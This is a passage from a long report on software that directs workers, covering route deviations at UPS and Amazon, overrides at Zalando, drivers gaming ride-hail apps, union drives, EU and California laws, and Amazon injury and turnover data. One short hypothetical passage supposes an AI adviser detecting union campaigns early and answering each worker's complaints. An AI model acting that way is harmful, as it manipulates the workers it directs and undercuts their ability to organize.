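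In the Shanghai study, the researchers calculated the ideal routes themselves, without knowing what navigation tools the couriers had. The couriers may never have seen these routes, so the study doesn't show that they disobeyed an instruction. Its results are better evidence of what software could add than of what workers do with its advice. The routes also minimized only travel time, so a courier who waited to visit an office until someone was there to sign would have looked inefficient.

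Drivers know many such things, including where to park, which roads are hard to drive in heavy traffic and which stops go well together (MIT News, *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams*). In 2021 Amazon and MIT held a contest to build this knowledge into route planning. They gave contestants data on 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers had completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, according to *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). More than 2,000 people took part. The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, kept the standard traveling salesman problem but added constraints they had identified from the drivers' routes.

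Other companies besides Amazon also learn from drivers' deviations. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) reports that leading delivery companies all let experienced drivers depart from the plan when necessary, partly to find ways to improve their algorithms. According to a student case study on Harvard D3, UPS asked drivers who left ORION's route to explain why, and used the explanation to refine the software if the driver's route turned out to be faster.

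UPS had already learned that routes that worked well on a computer could be bad on the road. According to INFORMS (2016), a professional society for operations research, ORION's first algorithms were difficult to use in practice, and the company had to rethink them. The finished system cost more than $295 million. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), who were UPS's own developers, expected it to save $300 million to $400 million a year. They say the company also had to change its management practices extensively so that drivers and executives would accept the system.

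Some of ORION's correct instructions looked wrong. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* describes a demonstration route on which the software sent the driver past several homes with deliveries due because it was cheaper to return later. Jack Levis, who led the project, told the mapping company Esri that time, the third dimension, is hard to see on a two-dimensional map. To the driver, a correct instruction to pass a stop looks much like a software error.

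The further the adviser's plans go beyond what people would think of themselves, the harder it will be for workers to tell a brilliant instruction from a mistaken one. If they follow every instruction, nobody will catch the adviser's mistakes, but if they follow only what makes sense to them, they will reject some of its best ideas. The adviser could explain its reasons, but explanations take time, and workers may not be able to check them.

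### Managers who override the software

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that managers at a car-parts retailer lowered profit overall when they overrode the software's decisions. The managers did worse than the software with mature and declining products but better with products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that newer products have little sales history for the software to learn from. Similarly, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts when data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

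The online fashion retailer Zalando ran two larger experiments, reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024). Its software sets most discounts, but managers who specialize in a type of clothing can override it with a bigger one. The first experiment covered 32,000 products for which the company's forecasts suggested that the manager's price would do badly. Blocking a random selection of these overrides raised profit. The second covered 650,000 products and blocked overrides whether or not they looked promising. Revenue fell, and profit didn't change significantly.

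The second result combines the effects of good and bad decisions. Overrides with good forecasts raised profit, while those with bad forecasts again appeared to lower it, though the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. Zalando's managers may notice a fashion trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they apply the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can set a different one for each.

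Huelden and colleagues suggest keeping the overrides that are forecast to do well and blocking the rest. But the forecast depends on the company's own model of demand, so if a manager overrides a price because that model has missed something, the forecast may miss it too. The forecasts worked well enough on average at Zalando, but they would be least reliable in the unusual cases where a person's objection matters most.

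Some overrides have little to do with knowledge. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), which also describes a field experiment, found that store managers put off orders when the software recommended them and rushed to order when it didn't. The Amazon warehouse managers who overrode the company's staffing tools seem to have had both good and bad reasons. IT之家 reports that some wanted to keep extra workers in their own areas, while others said the software reacted too strongly to brief drops in package volume. One asked whether it accounted for the fact that a large, strong worker would be far better at clearing a backlog than a tiny 67-year-old colleague. Soft information of this kind helped managers outperform the algorithm in Peru.

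Amazon's planners wanted to enforce the algorithm's recommendations partly to measure its accuracy. They could instead copy Zalando and enforce them only on randomly chosen shifts, letting managers use their discretion the rest of the time.

### What small deviations do to a long plan

A low deviation rate can look alarming in a plan with many linked steps. If workers deviate from each step with a probability of 5.8 percent, and every step is independent of the others, the chance that a 20-step plan runs exactly as written is

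(1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 0.30.

About 70 percent of such plans would therefore include at least one deviation. The rate comes from packing boxes, so it may be far too high or too low for other work.

Deviations are also probably not independent of one another. The same packer may dislike tight boxes all day, and a late truck can disrupt every task that follows. If all the deviations occurred in one plan out of ten, and each step in those plans had a 58 percent chance of a deviation, the average would still be 5.8 percent, but about 90 percent of plans would run exactly as written.

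The soft-drink routes show such clustering. Drivers departed from the planned sequence on about 42 percent of the segments between stops across all routes, and on 55 percent of segments on the routes they changed. They followed a quarter of the routes exactly, but would have followed fewer than one in a thousand exactly if each segment had been independent. The clustering is partly due to the fact that a driver who visits one stop early also changes the segments around it.

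Even when a plan doesn't run as written, the loss may be small. Suppose each of the 20 steps is a package that takes a minute to pack, and each deviation adds 20 seconds. The average plan has 1.16 deviations, which would add 23 seconds to 20 minutes of work, or about 2 percent. Some deviations would save time instead, as when the packer knows the teapot won't fit.

Departing from an instruction does much more harm when later steps can't adapt. Using a bigger box than instructed rarely affects the next package, but installing a part the wrong way round may stop everyone further down an assembly line. An adviser could revise the plan, as route software does when a driver takes a different turn, but only if it registered the change before the next worker built on that change.

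## How do workers resist, and how far does it limit the system?

A packer who swaps the recommended box for a bigger one is usually still trying to get the package out. Workers also depart from instructions that suit the company but reduce their pay, make their work harder or put them at risk. A driver can do this alone by turning down trips, but raising the price of trips usually takes many drivers acting together. Changing what the software is allowed to do to drivers has mostly taken unions, courts and legislatures.

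### Playing the rules alone

Drivers work out an app's rules by trial and error and by comparing notes. Lindsey Cameron told Knowledge at Wharton that drivers turn the app on and off, move to busier areas, and decline several rides in a row to try to raise the surge price.

Declining low offers can raise a driver's earnings even if it doesn't change the price. Suppose offers pay either $6 or $14 with equal probability, every trip takes 20 minutes, and a free driver gets an offer every 4 minutes. A driver who accepts everything averages $10 per 24 minutes, or $25 an hour. A driver who accepts only $14 offers waits 8 minutes on average and earns $30 an hour. But the platform can make selective drivers wait longer. If it sends them an offer only every 8 minutes, they earn about $23 an hour, less than the $25 they would earn by accepting everything.

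Running a second app restores the advantage of holding out. If a driver runs Uber and Lyft at once, and each sends an offer every 8 minutes, an offer again arrives every 4 minutes on average and holding out earns $30 an hour. Bonuses for consecutive trips or for a weekly total reduce this advantage, because a driver who splits the week between two companies is less likely to earn them.

Dispatch software that predicts refusals, as DiDi's does, can also work around them without punishing anyone. A driver who always refuses suburban trips then gets fewer suburban offers, and the passenger may never notice.

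### Logging off together

In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport turned off their apps at the same time, several times a night. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares. After a minute or two, the drivers turned the apps back on to accept rides at the higher price.

For a driver who usually earns $24 an hour, two minutes offline costs 80 cents, so even a $5 surge is well worth it. But the group is hard to hold together, because a driver who stays online while the others log off gets the next passenger immediately. If enough drivers do that, there is no shortage. An airport parking lot is a good place to try because the same people wait there every night and can see who stays online. Across a whole city, drivers would have to trust strangers, and the surge would attract others who had never joined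 in.

When researchers described similar log-offs in London and New York in 2017, Uber replied that the practice was neither widespread nor allowed, and that the company had technical safeguards against it. A simple safeguard would be to count drivers as available for five minutes after they go offline. Newer pay systems have probably weakened the tactic too, because where Uber sets the fare and the driver's pay separately, a higher fare doesn't necessarily raise the driver's pay.

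Online forums let couriers coordinate refusals in much the same way. Bloomberg reported in 2021 on #DeclineNow, a Facebook group that urged DoorDash couriers to reject any delivery paying less than $7. DoorDash let couriers refuse offers but reserved some perks for those who accepted at least 70 percent. Couriers outside the group could also take the orders that members declined.

### Why most drivers go along

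Many drivers don't see themselves as fighting the app. Over seven years of research, Cameron (2024) was surprised to find that many liked the work, because most earlier studies had predicted that standardized tasks and surveillance would make it a typical bad job. *(Relative) Freedom in Algorithms*, an earlier version of the research, attributes drivers' enjoyment to the way the software splits the work into segments, which lets them make choices more often.

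Cameron argues that drivers who follow the app's nudges and drivers who manipulate its inputs both come to feel skillful and end up consenting, in the sense that they participate actively and enthusiastically in ways that serve the company. Drivers who spend an evening outwitting the surge map, for example, still give rides during that time.

This is a convincing account of ride-hailing, where the company mainly needs enough drivers online and it matters little who takes which trip. It is also hard to disprove, because obeying the system and gaming it both count as consent. Drivers who quit or strike would be the clearest counterexamples, but a study of working drivers will tend to include fewer of those who quit.

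Fear also explains some of the cooperation. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. People follow most instructions even in jobs that offer little choice. Alibaba's packers followed the software's instructions for about 94 percent of packages.

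An adviser could copy what works here by offering each worker two or three useful tasks instead of one. That would be easy when any of the tasks serves the plan, but would help much less when one particular weld must be done by noon.

### Strikes and union drives

When some couriers strike by logging off an app, the shortage can automatically raise pay for those who keep working, which weakens the strike. Strikers may also lose work afterward. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna, Italy, that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. Because the system treated all missed shifts the same, it didn't have to identify strikers to penalize them.

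Some strikes succeed anyway. In August 2016, Deliveroo couriers in London stopped work over a trial that replaced hourly pay with £3.75 per delivery. After several days of protests, the company made the trial optional.

Warehouse workers have the advantage of meeting one another every day. Employees at Amazon's warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, campaigned for a union mainly because of high quotas, constant monitoring and too little time to rest, according to an article carried by the Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations. Pay was a smaller issue, since workers earned at least $15.30 an hour, more than twice the state's minimum wage. In April 2021 they voted against the union by 1,798 to 738. *Crushing Unions, by Any Means Necessary*, a strongly pro-union account, attributes the defeat to Amazon's campaign against the union.

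Amazon's management software was part of that campaign. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) draws on court documents obtained by a freedom of information request and 42 interviews with workers. Amazon used the devices that normally direct and discipline workers to send them anti-union messages and ask questions that workers thought were meant to gauge their sympathies. Boguslaw (2025), in a summary of the research, reports that staff scanned workers at the meetings where managers argued against the union. The scans checked workers' efficiency and disciplinary records and reminded them that the company was watching.

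In a second tactic, which Wiggin calls "algorithmic slack-cutting", Amazon quickly made working conditions more humane so that employees would feel better about their jobs. Software makes this easier because a company that uses it to enforce the pace of work can relax a threshold for the whole building and tighten it again after the vote, without having to persuade dozens of supervisors to go easy on people. Wiggin also found that Amazon exploited patterns of social media activity that algorithmic management had encouraged.

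Interviews and court documents can show what Amazon did, but not how many votes its actions changed. At least 531 of the 2,536 voters would have had to switch sides for the union to win. A second vote in 2022 was much closer, with 993 against, 875 for, and 416 ballots disputed. Soon afterward, workers at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse voted for a union by 2,654 to 2,131, so close control by software doesn't always prevent workers from organizing. They did not get a contract quickly, because Amazon challenged the result and refused to negotiate.

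An adviser that talked constantly with every worker could probably detect a campaign earlier than Amazon did and answer each person's complaints individually. Workers would need a way to talk to each other without going through it.

Unions can also change what a system is used for without getting rid of it. According to Wood's review, *Algorithmic Management*, works councils (elected bodies that represent employees) have significantly influenced such systems at several German companies, but they achieved little where few workers belonged to a union. One study in the review examined wearable devices that standardize tasks. The devices reduced both the decisions workers made and the number of jobs in labor-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, but they made work less intense where workers had strong bargaining power. The study covered only the short term, but it suggests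 that a strong union may secure more of the benefit for workers even if the software still controls the task.

### What the law forbids a machine to decide

A law has a more lasting effect than a log-off, which causes a surge that ends within minutes. The broadest such law is the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

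The directive also protects workers' ability to organize. Platforms may not use automated systems to process workers' private conversations or to predict whether they will join a union or strike. They must provide a private channel for workers to contact one another, and may not monitor it. This would help workers trust strangers across a city. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before making major changes to the software, and platforms with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

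Software may still assign jobs, set the pay for each one and rank workers, as long as the platform discloses the main criteria. But the more closely the software directs people, the more likely the platform is to count as their employer. Under the directive, evidence of direction and control creates a presumption of employment unless the platform proves otherwise. Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025) reports that courts in France, Italy and Spain have already cited algorithmic direction when ruling that platform workers were employees. Top courts in Sweden and Hungary ruled that workers were not employees in cases where they thought the workers had real autonomy. A platform that wants to keep using contractors therefore has a legal reason to steer them with incentives instead of commands.

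EU governments had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labor laws (Stawiska 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The EU's top court can fine countries for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its late whistleblower law.

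A law may change little until authorities enforce it. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that food couriers were employees, and a 2021 law did the same. Glovo, the largest delivery platform there, kept hiring couriers as self-employed contractors, EUobserver reports. According to Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?*, labor inspectors and even middle managers knew a year later that the changes made in response to the law were cosmetic, but the authorities had enforced no penalties. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

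The EU's general data protection law already limits automated decisions, and regulators have begun to use it against platforms. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that, without any human involvement, Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

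The United States has no comparable national law. California enacted the first state law on warehouse quotas in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar ones. California's law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas in writing. It also forbids quotas that leave workers too little time to take breaks or to walk to and use the restroom. In 2024 the state's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon again denied having fixed quotas.

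California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated discipline in 2025 but signed a new version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as managers' evaluations or personnel files, and the worker must get written notice, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). Before the bill passed, Allwork.Space reported that its effective date was July 1, 2027.

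Unions pushed hard for the law. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that they told Newsom their support for a presidential run would depend on a package of nine AI bills, and that they won seven. The new laws also forbid employers to use AI to predict workers' emotional states. Johnson quotes a health care worker who answers patients' calls and whose hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy.

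The table compares what each law reserves for people.

| Law | What software may not decide alone | What software may still do |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Restricting, suspending or ending a worker's account or contract | Assign jobs, set pay and rank workers, with disclosure |
| EU data protection law, in the Uber case | Suspending or removing a driver | Flag a driver for a person to review |
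| California's SB 947 | Disciplining or firing an employee | Recommend either one, if a person corroborates it |
| California's warehouse quota law | Nothing specific, but it limits the quotas themselves | Set and enforce lawful quotas |

Human review could prevent many mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or roughly 15 percent of everyone surveyed, were later cleared, though the sample may not represent all platform workers. But a reviewer who looks only at records produced by the same software may repeat its errors. Under SB 947, for example, a warehouse manager might corroborate a dismissal with a personnel file full of warnings that the software had prompted.

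### What resistance costs the company

Requiring a person to check every punishment need not be expensive. Amazon issued 13,000 "disciplines" in a year at Staten Island. Checking each one for 15 minutes would take 3,250 hours, or fewer than two full-time employees. Investigating each one for two hours would take about 13 employees.

Penalties for breaking the law can be much larger. The Dutch fine equaled about 2 percent of Uber's worldwide revenue in 2024, and Spain wants more than half as much from Glovo. Such amounts give a company good reason to add a human reviewer, but not to stop directing people by software.

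The losses from gaming are harder to measure because some of them fall on others. When drivers create an artificial surge, passengers pay more and the platform may collect a share of the higher fare, though it loses the riders who give up. DiDi's newest matching system increased completed trips by 3.9 percent, apparently in large part by predicting refusals better. That gain roughly indicates how many trips are lost to ordinary refusals and cancellations. The older system probably lost at least a few percent of its trips to refusals, but many of those could be recovered without drivers becoming more obedient.

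So far, resistance has changed pay, penalties and the pace of work more than it has reduced software's role in directing people. Laws like these would barely slow an adviser that gave a worker hundreds of instructions a day and left the occasional dismissal to a person. Workers it couldn't replace would be a bigger obstacle. If only 30 technicians knew how to run a chip plant, they could stop it by staying home, and a surge bonus wouldn't bring in anyone else who could do the job. The adviser could train substitutes, but until they were ready, it would need the technicians' consent.

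## What does algorithmic direction do to burnout, injury and staff turnover?

Chip-plant technicians, who could stop production by staying home, could also leave one by one because of exhaustion, injury or a better job. These losses take months to appear, and the Alibaba, Yokohama and debt-collection studies lasted a month or less. The evidence on health therefore comes mostly from surveys, injury records and companies' internal research.

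### How direction by software could cause burnout

Burnout is a combination of exhaustion, cynicism about one's job and a sense of accomplishing little, brought on by prolonged stress at work. Researchers often explain it with the job demands-resources model. Demands are whatever takes effort, such as a fast pace or angry customers. Resources, such as useful feedback, friendly colleagues and a say in how to do the job, help people cope or make the work worthwhile. Stress builds when demands exceed resources. A picker has high demands and few resources if they have to handle an item every 12 seconds, can't choose the order or the method, know that the software records every pause, and have no time to talk to anyone.

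Software can also make a job less stressful. *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* (Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues, 2024) argues that the software reduces workers' autonomy and the mental challenge of their tasks, but may also remove obstacles and uncertainty. For example, a picker with a scanner doesn't have to hunt for the right aisle. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure which effect is larger.

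### What the reviews and surveys found

The most thorough recent review is *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation* (Martín, Jelenko and colleagues, 2025), written for a network of European workplace safety institutes. It covers 33 journal articles, selected from 641 search results, and six reports by public institutions, all published between 2022 and 2024. The review concludes that algorithmic management tends to increase workload and time pressure while reducing workers' control and their contact with one another, which raises the risk of stress and burnout.

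Much of this evidence comes from surveys, interviews and case studies, which can't establish that the software caused the harm. For example, employers with already hectic workplaces may be more likely to buy such software. *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* (Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the review, calls for studies that follow workers over time, and notes that evidence of benefits is limited and largely theoretical.

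In a survey of 5,141 workers in Nordic countries, stress was nearly twice as high where employers used algorithmic management intensively as where they didn't use it. In the EU-wide OSH Pulse survey, each step up in the intensity of algorithmic management was associated with 16.5 percent more health problems.

A newer analysis of the same EU survey, *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026), gives smaller numbers. It covers 27,242 workers interviewed by phone in spring 2022. They reported whether their organization used digital devices to monitor them, to allocate their tasks or hours automatically, and to have third parties rate their performance. Each additional function was associated with 6 to 11 percent higher odds of five kinds of health problem, after adjusting for age, education and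 other stressors at work.

The odds of stress, depression or anxiety were 6 percent higher for each function. If 25 percent of workers with none of the three functions had this problem, about 28 percent of otherwise similar workers with all three would have it. The odds were 85 percent higher for each additional ordinary stressor, such as time pressure or bullying. One such stressor would bring the 25 percent to about 38 percent.

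The 6 percent may understate the effect of the software, because Müller and colleagues adjusted for time pressure and lack of autonomy, which excludes any harm the software does by causing them. It could also overstate the effect if people who feel unwell are more likely to notice or mention that their employer monitors them. The question about allocation also covers shifts, so a nurse with an automated schedule gives the same answer as a picker who gets a new instruction every few seconds.

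Monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health. It was associated with 9 to 14 percent higher odds of each of the five problems, while automatic allocation was linked only to muscle and joint pain and to headaches or eyestrain. The overall link with accidents and injuries was significant only in Greece and Sweden.

Some smaller studies have looked at how management software might lead to poor health. Zayid, Alzubi and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Algorithmic Management Practices Affect Workforce Well-Being?*, tested burnout as a link between the two by surveying 666 people at small and medium-sized manufacturers in Istanbul. They surveyed each person only once, so they couldn't observe whether the burnout followed the software. *The impact of perceived algorithmic management on employees' physical and mental health* attributes part of the harm to frustrated autonomy and fear of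 being replaced by AI. The debt collectors who thought they had an AI coach reported a similar fear.

### Injury rates at Amazon

Injury records are more objective than surveys, and the most detailed ones for closely directed work come from Amazon. American warehouses must report injuries and illnesses that need more than first aid to OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. The standard rate is

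recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked,

where 200,000 is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year.

According to the Senate HELP Committee, Amazon's American warehouses had 6.54 such injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, compared with 4.8 for the whole industry, including Amazon. The committee calculated that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in each year from 2017 to 2023.

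Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees.

| Year | Amazon warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

Amazon defends this choice by saying that the buildings it includes have 1,400 employees on average. But it employs nearly 80 percent of the people in warehouses of that size, so the average it compares itself with mostly reflects its own warehouses. Suppose its large warehouses had 6 injuries per 100 workers and its competitors' had 3. The average would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4, and Amazon would look only 11 percent worse than average even though its rate was twice that of its competitors.

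The size of the improvement also depends on the starting year. The rate fell by 27 percent from 2019 to 2023, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, and the decline from 2017 was only about 10 percent.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, found in *Failure to Deliver* (2025) that Amazon's serious injury rate in 2024 was still nearly twice that of its peers, and that 38 percent of Amazon's warehouse workers were in buildings where the overall injury rate had risen since 2023. The center's *‘Get back to work’* reports that Amazon had 39 percent of the country's warehouse workers in 2024 and 56 percent of the serious injuries. Those shares also imply a rate about twice that of other warehouses, since (56/39) / (44/61) is about 2.

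Amazon reports that the injury rate at its American warehouses fell by another 16 percent in 2025 and is now 39 percent lower than in 2019. A 39 percent drop from the 2019 figure in the table would leave about 5.5 injuries per 100 workers. Part of the decline may reflect a general trend, because workplace injuries and illnesses in American private industry fell in 2025 for the third year in a row, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

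The company also says that injuries causing missed work have fallen by 79 percent in six years, although they didn't fall in 2025. An injured worker who gets an easier job instead of going home doesn't count toward that figure. An analysis by NELP, a workers' rights group, put Amazon's rate of such "light duty" injuries at 5.1 per 100 workers, compared with 1.6 in the rest of the industry (The Nation, 2024). Amazon replied that the reporting categories are "subjective" and that competitors report their injuries under different codes.

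The Senate committee also suspects that Amazon's first aid clinics keep some injuries out of the records by delaying referrals to doctors. Amazon denies this and says OSHA found only small clerical errors in its records.

### Does a faster pace cause the injuries?

Comparing companies can't separate the effect of work pace from the effects of other differences, such as equipment or shift length. Amazon's analysts tried to isolate the effect of pace, and the Senate committee obtained some of their work.

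Amazon's Project Soteria, which began in 2020, examined 42 possible influences on injuries. Early in the pandemic, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for slowness and allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Soteria's analysts concluded that both changes lowered the risk of injury, and estimated that every 15 additional hours of flexible time off made a worker 15 percent less likely to report an injury. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness. They asked Amazon to keep the two policies, but senior leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries that wouldn't hurt productivity or on-time delivery.

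The pandemic also changed many other things, including who came to work and what customers ordered. The link between warnings and injuries could also exist because injuries lead to warnings. Someone whose back hurts may slow down, get a warning and only then report the injury.

A second Amazon team, Core AI, reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. Workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100, and the team suggested that slower workers might be inherently more "frail". But its data didn't follow individuals over time, so the team couldn't tell whether people got hurt because they were slow or slowed down because they were hurt. One worker told the committee that a shoulder injury had cut his rate from 212 picks an hour to 55. Cases like his would make slow work look dangerous in Core AI's data. The team also had no data on targets, and it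 acknowledged that people with high targets might rush and get hurt more often.

A third project, Elderwand, studied how many picks a person's lower back can tolerate. It recommended a maximum of 1,940 per ten-hour shift at robot warehouses, or about 216 an hour, excluding breaks. Workers averaged 2,398. The analysts estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, joints and tendons) by 19.1 percent.

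That estimate may be too high. Reducing picks from 2,398 to 1,940 is a cut of exactly 19.1 percent, so the estimate seems to assume that risk is proportional to the number of picks. Elderwand also estimated that injury risk rises by 0.7 to 0.9 percent for every additional 100 picks. If that is a relative increase, the limit would cut the risk by only about 3 to 4 percent.

Amazon says its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that Elderwand's forced breaks proved ineffective in a pilot. But the pilot was too small to measure any effect on injuries, and an Amazon witness testified that the software had been unable to enforce the limit. Amazon also points to a Washington State case in which a judge, after six weeks of testimony, ruled that the state had not shown Amazon's pace to be hazardous. The ruling was upheld on appeal.

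Amazon argues more broadly that injuries fell while deliveries got faster. It says the extra speed came from keeping products closer to customers and removing steps along the way. That is plausible, but if so, the trend doesn't show whether pickers can safely move faster. The Strategic Organizing Center found that injury levels rose by as much as 59 percent during Amazon's busiest periods in 2023. This fits the idea that pace affects injuries, though peak periods may also bring longer hours and less experienced staff.

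A link between pace and strain injuries is likely, because repeated movements stress the same muscles and joints. The size of the link is very uncertain, and Amazon hasn't released the data outsiders would need to estimate it.

### Robots and the kind of injury

Picking at a robot station involves less walking and hauling but more repetition, so it would likely reduce some injuries and increase others. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) used injury records to compare Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses. Severe injuries were about 40 percent lower at the robotic warehouses, while less severe injuries were 77 percent higher.

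The net effect on total injuries depends on how common severe and minor injuries are in conventional warehouses. If a conventional warehouse had 4 severe and 2 minor injuries per 100 workers, a robotic one would have 2.4 and 3.5, and the total would fall from 6 to 5.9. If the conventional warehouse had 2 severe and 4 minor injuries instead, the total would rise from 6 to 8.3.

Soteria's analysts proposed adding 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelf arrived at a station. That would have restored some of the rest that pickers used to get by walking. Amazon rejected the proposal after Core AI criticized it.

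### How quickly workers leave

The New York Times reported in 2021 that Amazon had been losing about 3 percent of its hourly workers every week even before the pandemic, or roughly 150 percent a year. In 2022 the news site Recode reported internal Amazon figures that put turnover at 123 percent in 2019 and 159 percent in 2020. Turnover in American transportation and warehousing as a whole was 46 and 59 percent in those years.

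These figures don't isolate the effect of software. Amazon's turnover also depends on holiday hiring, night shifts, local wages and dismissals. A fair test would compare turnover in similar warehouses before and after they introduced closer direction.

When staffing is steady, the average time a worker spends in the job is one divided by the yearly turnover:

average stay = staff / departures per year.

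A warehouse with 1,000 workers and 1,500 departures a year has an average stay of eight months. At 46 percent turnover, the average is about 26 months. Individual stays can vary widely. If two thirds of new hires quit after one month, the rest must stay an average of 22 months for the overall average to be eight.

Turnover causes only a modest loss of experience in a job that people learn quickly. Suppose newcomers need four weeks to reach full speed and produce half as much until then. Each hire then loses two weeks of output, which is about 6 percent of the total for a worker who stays eight months and 2 percent for one who stays 26 months. The loss is much greater in a job that takes two years to master. If workers left at a constant rate, annual turnover of 150 percent would leave only about 5 percent of hires in the job after two years, compared with 40 percent at 46 percent turnover.

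Software can lower this cost by bringing newcomers up to speed sooner, as the AI program did for customer-support agents. An employer with such a program has less reason to keep people, so better direction could increase turnover even if nobody finds the work more unpleasant. Newcomers can't get soft information from the program. Managers would also have less of it, because few could know a staff that changes every eight months as well as the managers in Peru knew their analysts.

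### Is the pace to blame, or the software?

Defenders of algorithmic management can object that a company decides how hard to push people and the software only carries out that decision. A foreman with a stopwatch could set the same 12-second target, and a company could use the same scanner to set an easy one.

For injuries, the objection seems mostly right. The strain on a worker's back depends on the number and weight of the items they lift, whoever assigns them. Soteria's findings, if they hold up, also concern penalties and time off rather than the instructions themselves. Couriers paid per delivery may skip rest without anyone telling them to, and *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens* cites research linking such pay to worse health than a salary.

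But software makes a punishing pace much easier to enforce, because scanners can time every movement of 1,000 people all day in a way no foreman could. Better planning can also make work harder when the target stays the same, by removing the walks and short waits in which people used to recover. The objection is weaker still for burnout, because workers directed this closely lose control over the order and method of their work, even at a comfortable pace.

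A clean test would give two groups the same target, with software directing one group and a person directing the other. Alibaba's experiment came close to this design, but it included only 50 pickers over 15 days, so it was very unlikely to detect a difference in injuries.

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from systems that protect workers. In a pilot at one Washington warehouse from April to June 2021, Amazon moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50 percent. The average pick rate dropped from 300 to 260 an hour at first, but ended up higher than before the pilot. One building may have had few injuries in three months, so the 50 percent drop could be partly due to chance. But the mechanism is plausible, because nine hours of picking at 300 an hour means 2,700 repetitions, while a worker who spends a quarter of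 that time on another job makes 2,025 and still does productive work in the remaining hours. The Senate committee found no evidence that Amazon made the program permanent, although the company has said publicly that it uses some job rotation.

Software can also assign less strenuous tasks. Amazon says its algorithms now direct workers to pick and stow more items between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5 percent and on the shoulder by 7 percent. It has not said how much this reduced injuries.

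Very short breaks seem to help less. Amazon's workstations prompt workers to stretch or do breathing exercises for 30 seconds every hour, but according to an internal document, these pauses had "not demonstrated any reduction" in musculoskeletal disorders.

There is less evidence about giving workers control. Röttgen and colleagues mention Volvo plants where, until the 1990s, partly self-managing groups planned their own work instead of repeating one narrow task. Bowdler and colleagues conclude that involving workers in designing a system reduces its harms, and that explaining how it works also helps, though less. Unions have negotiated limits on monitoring and automated decision-making. None of this evidence shows how much such designs reduce output.

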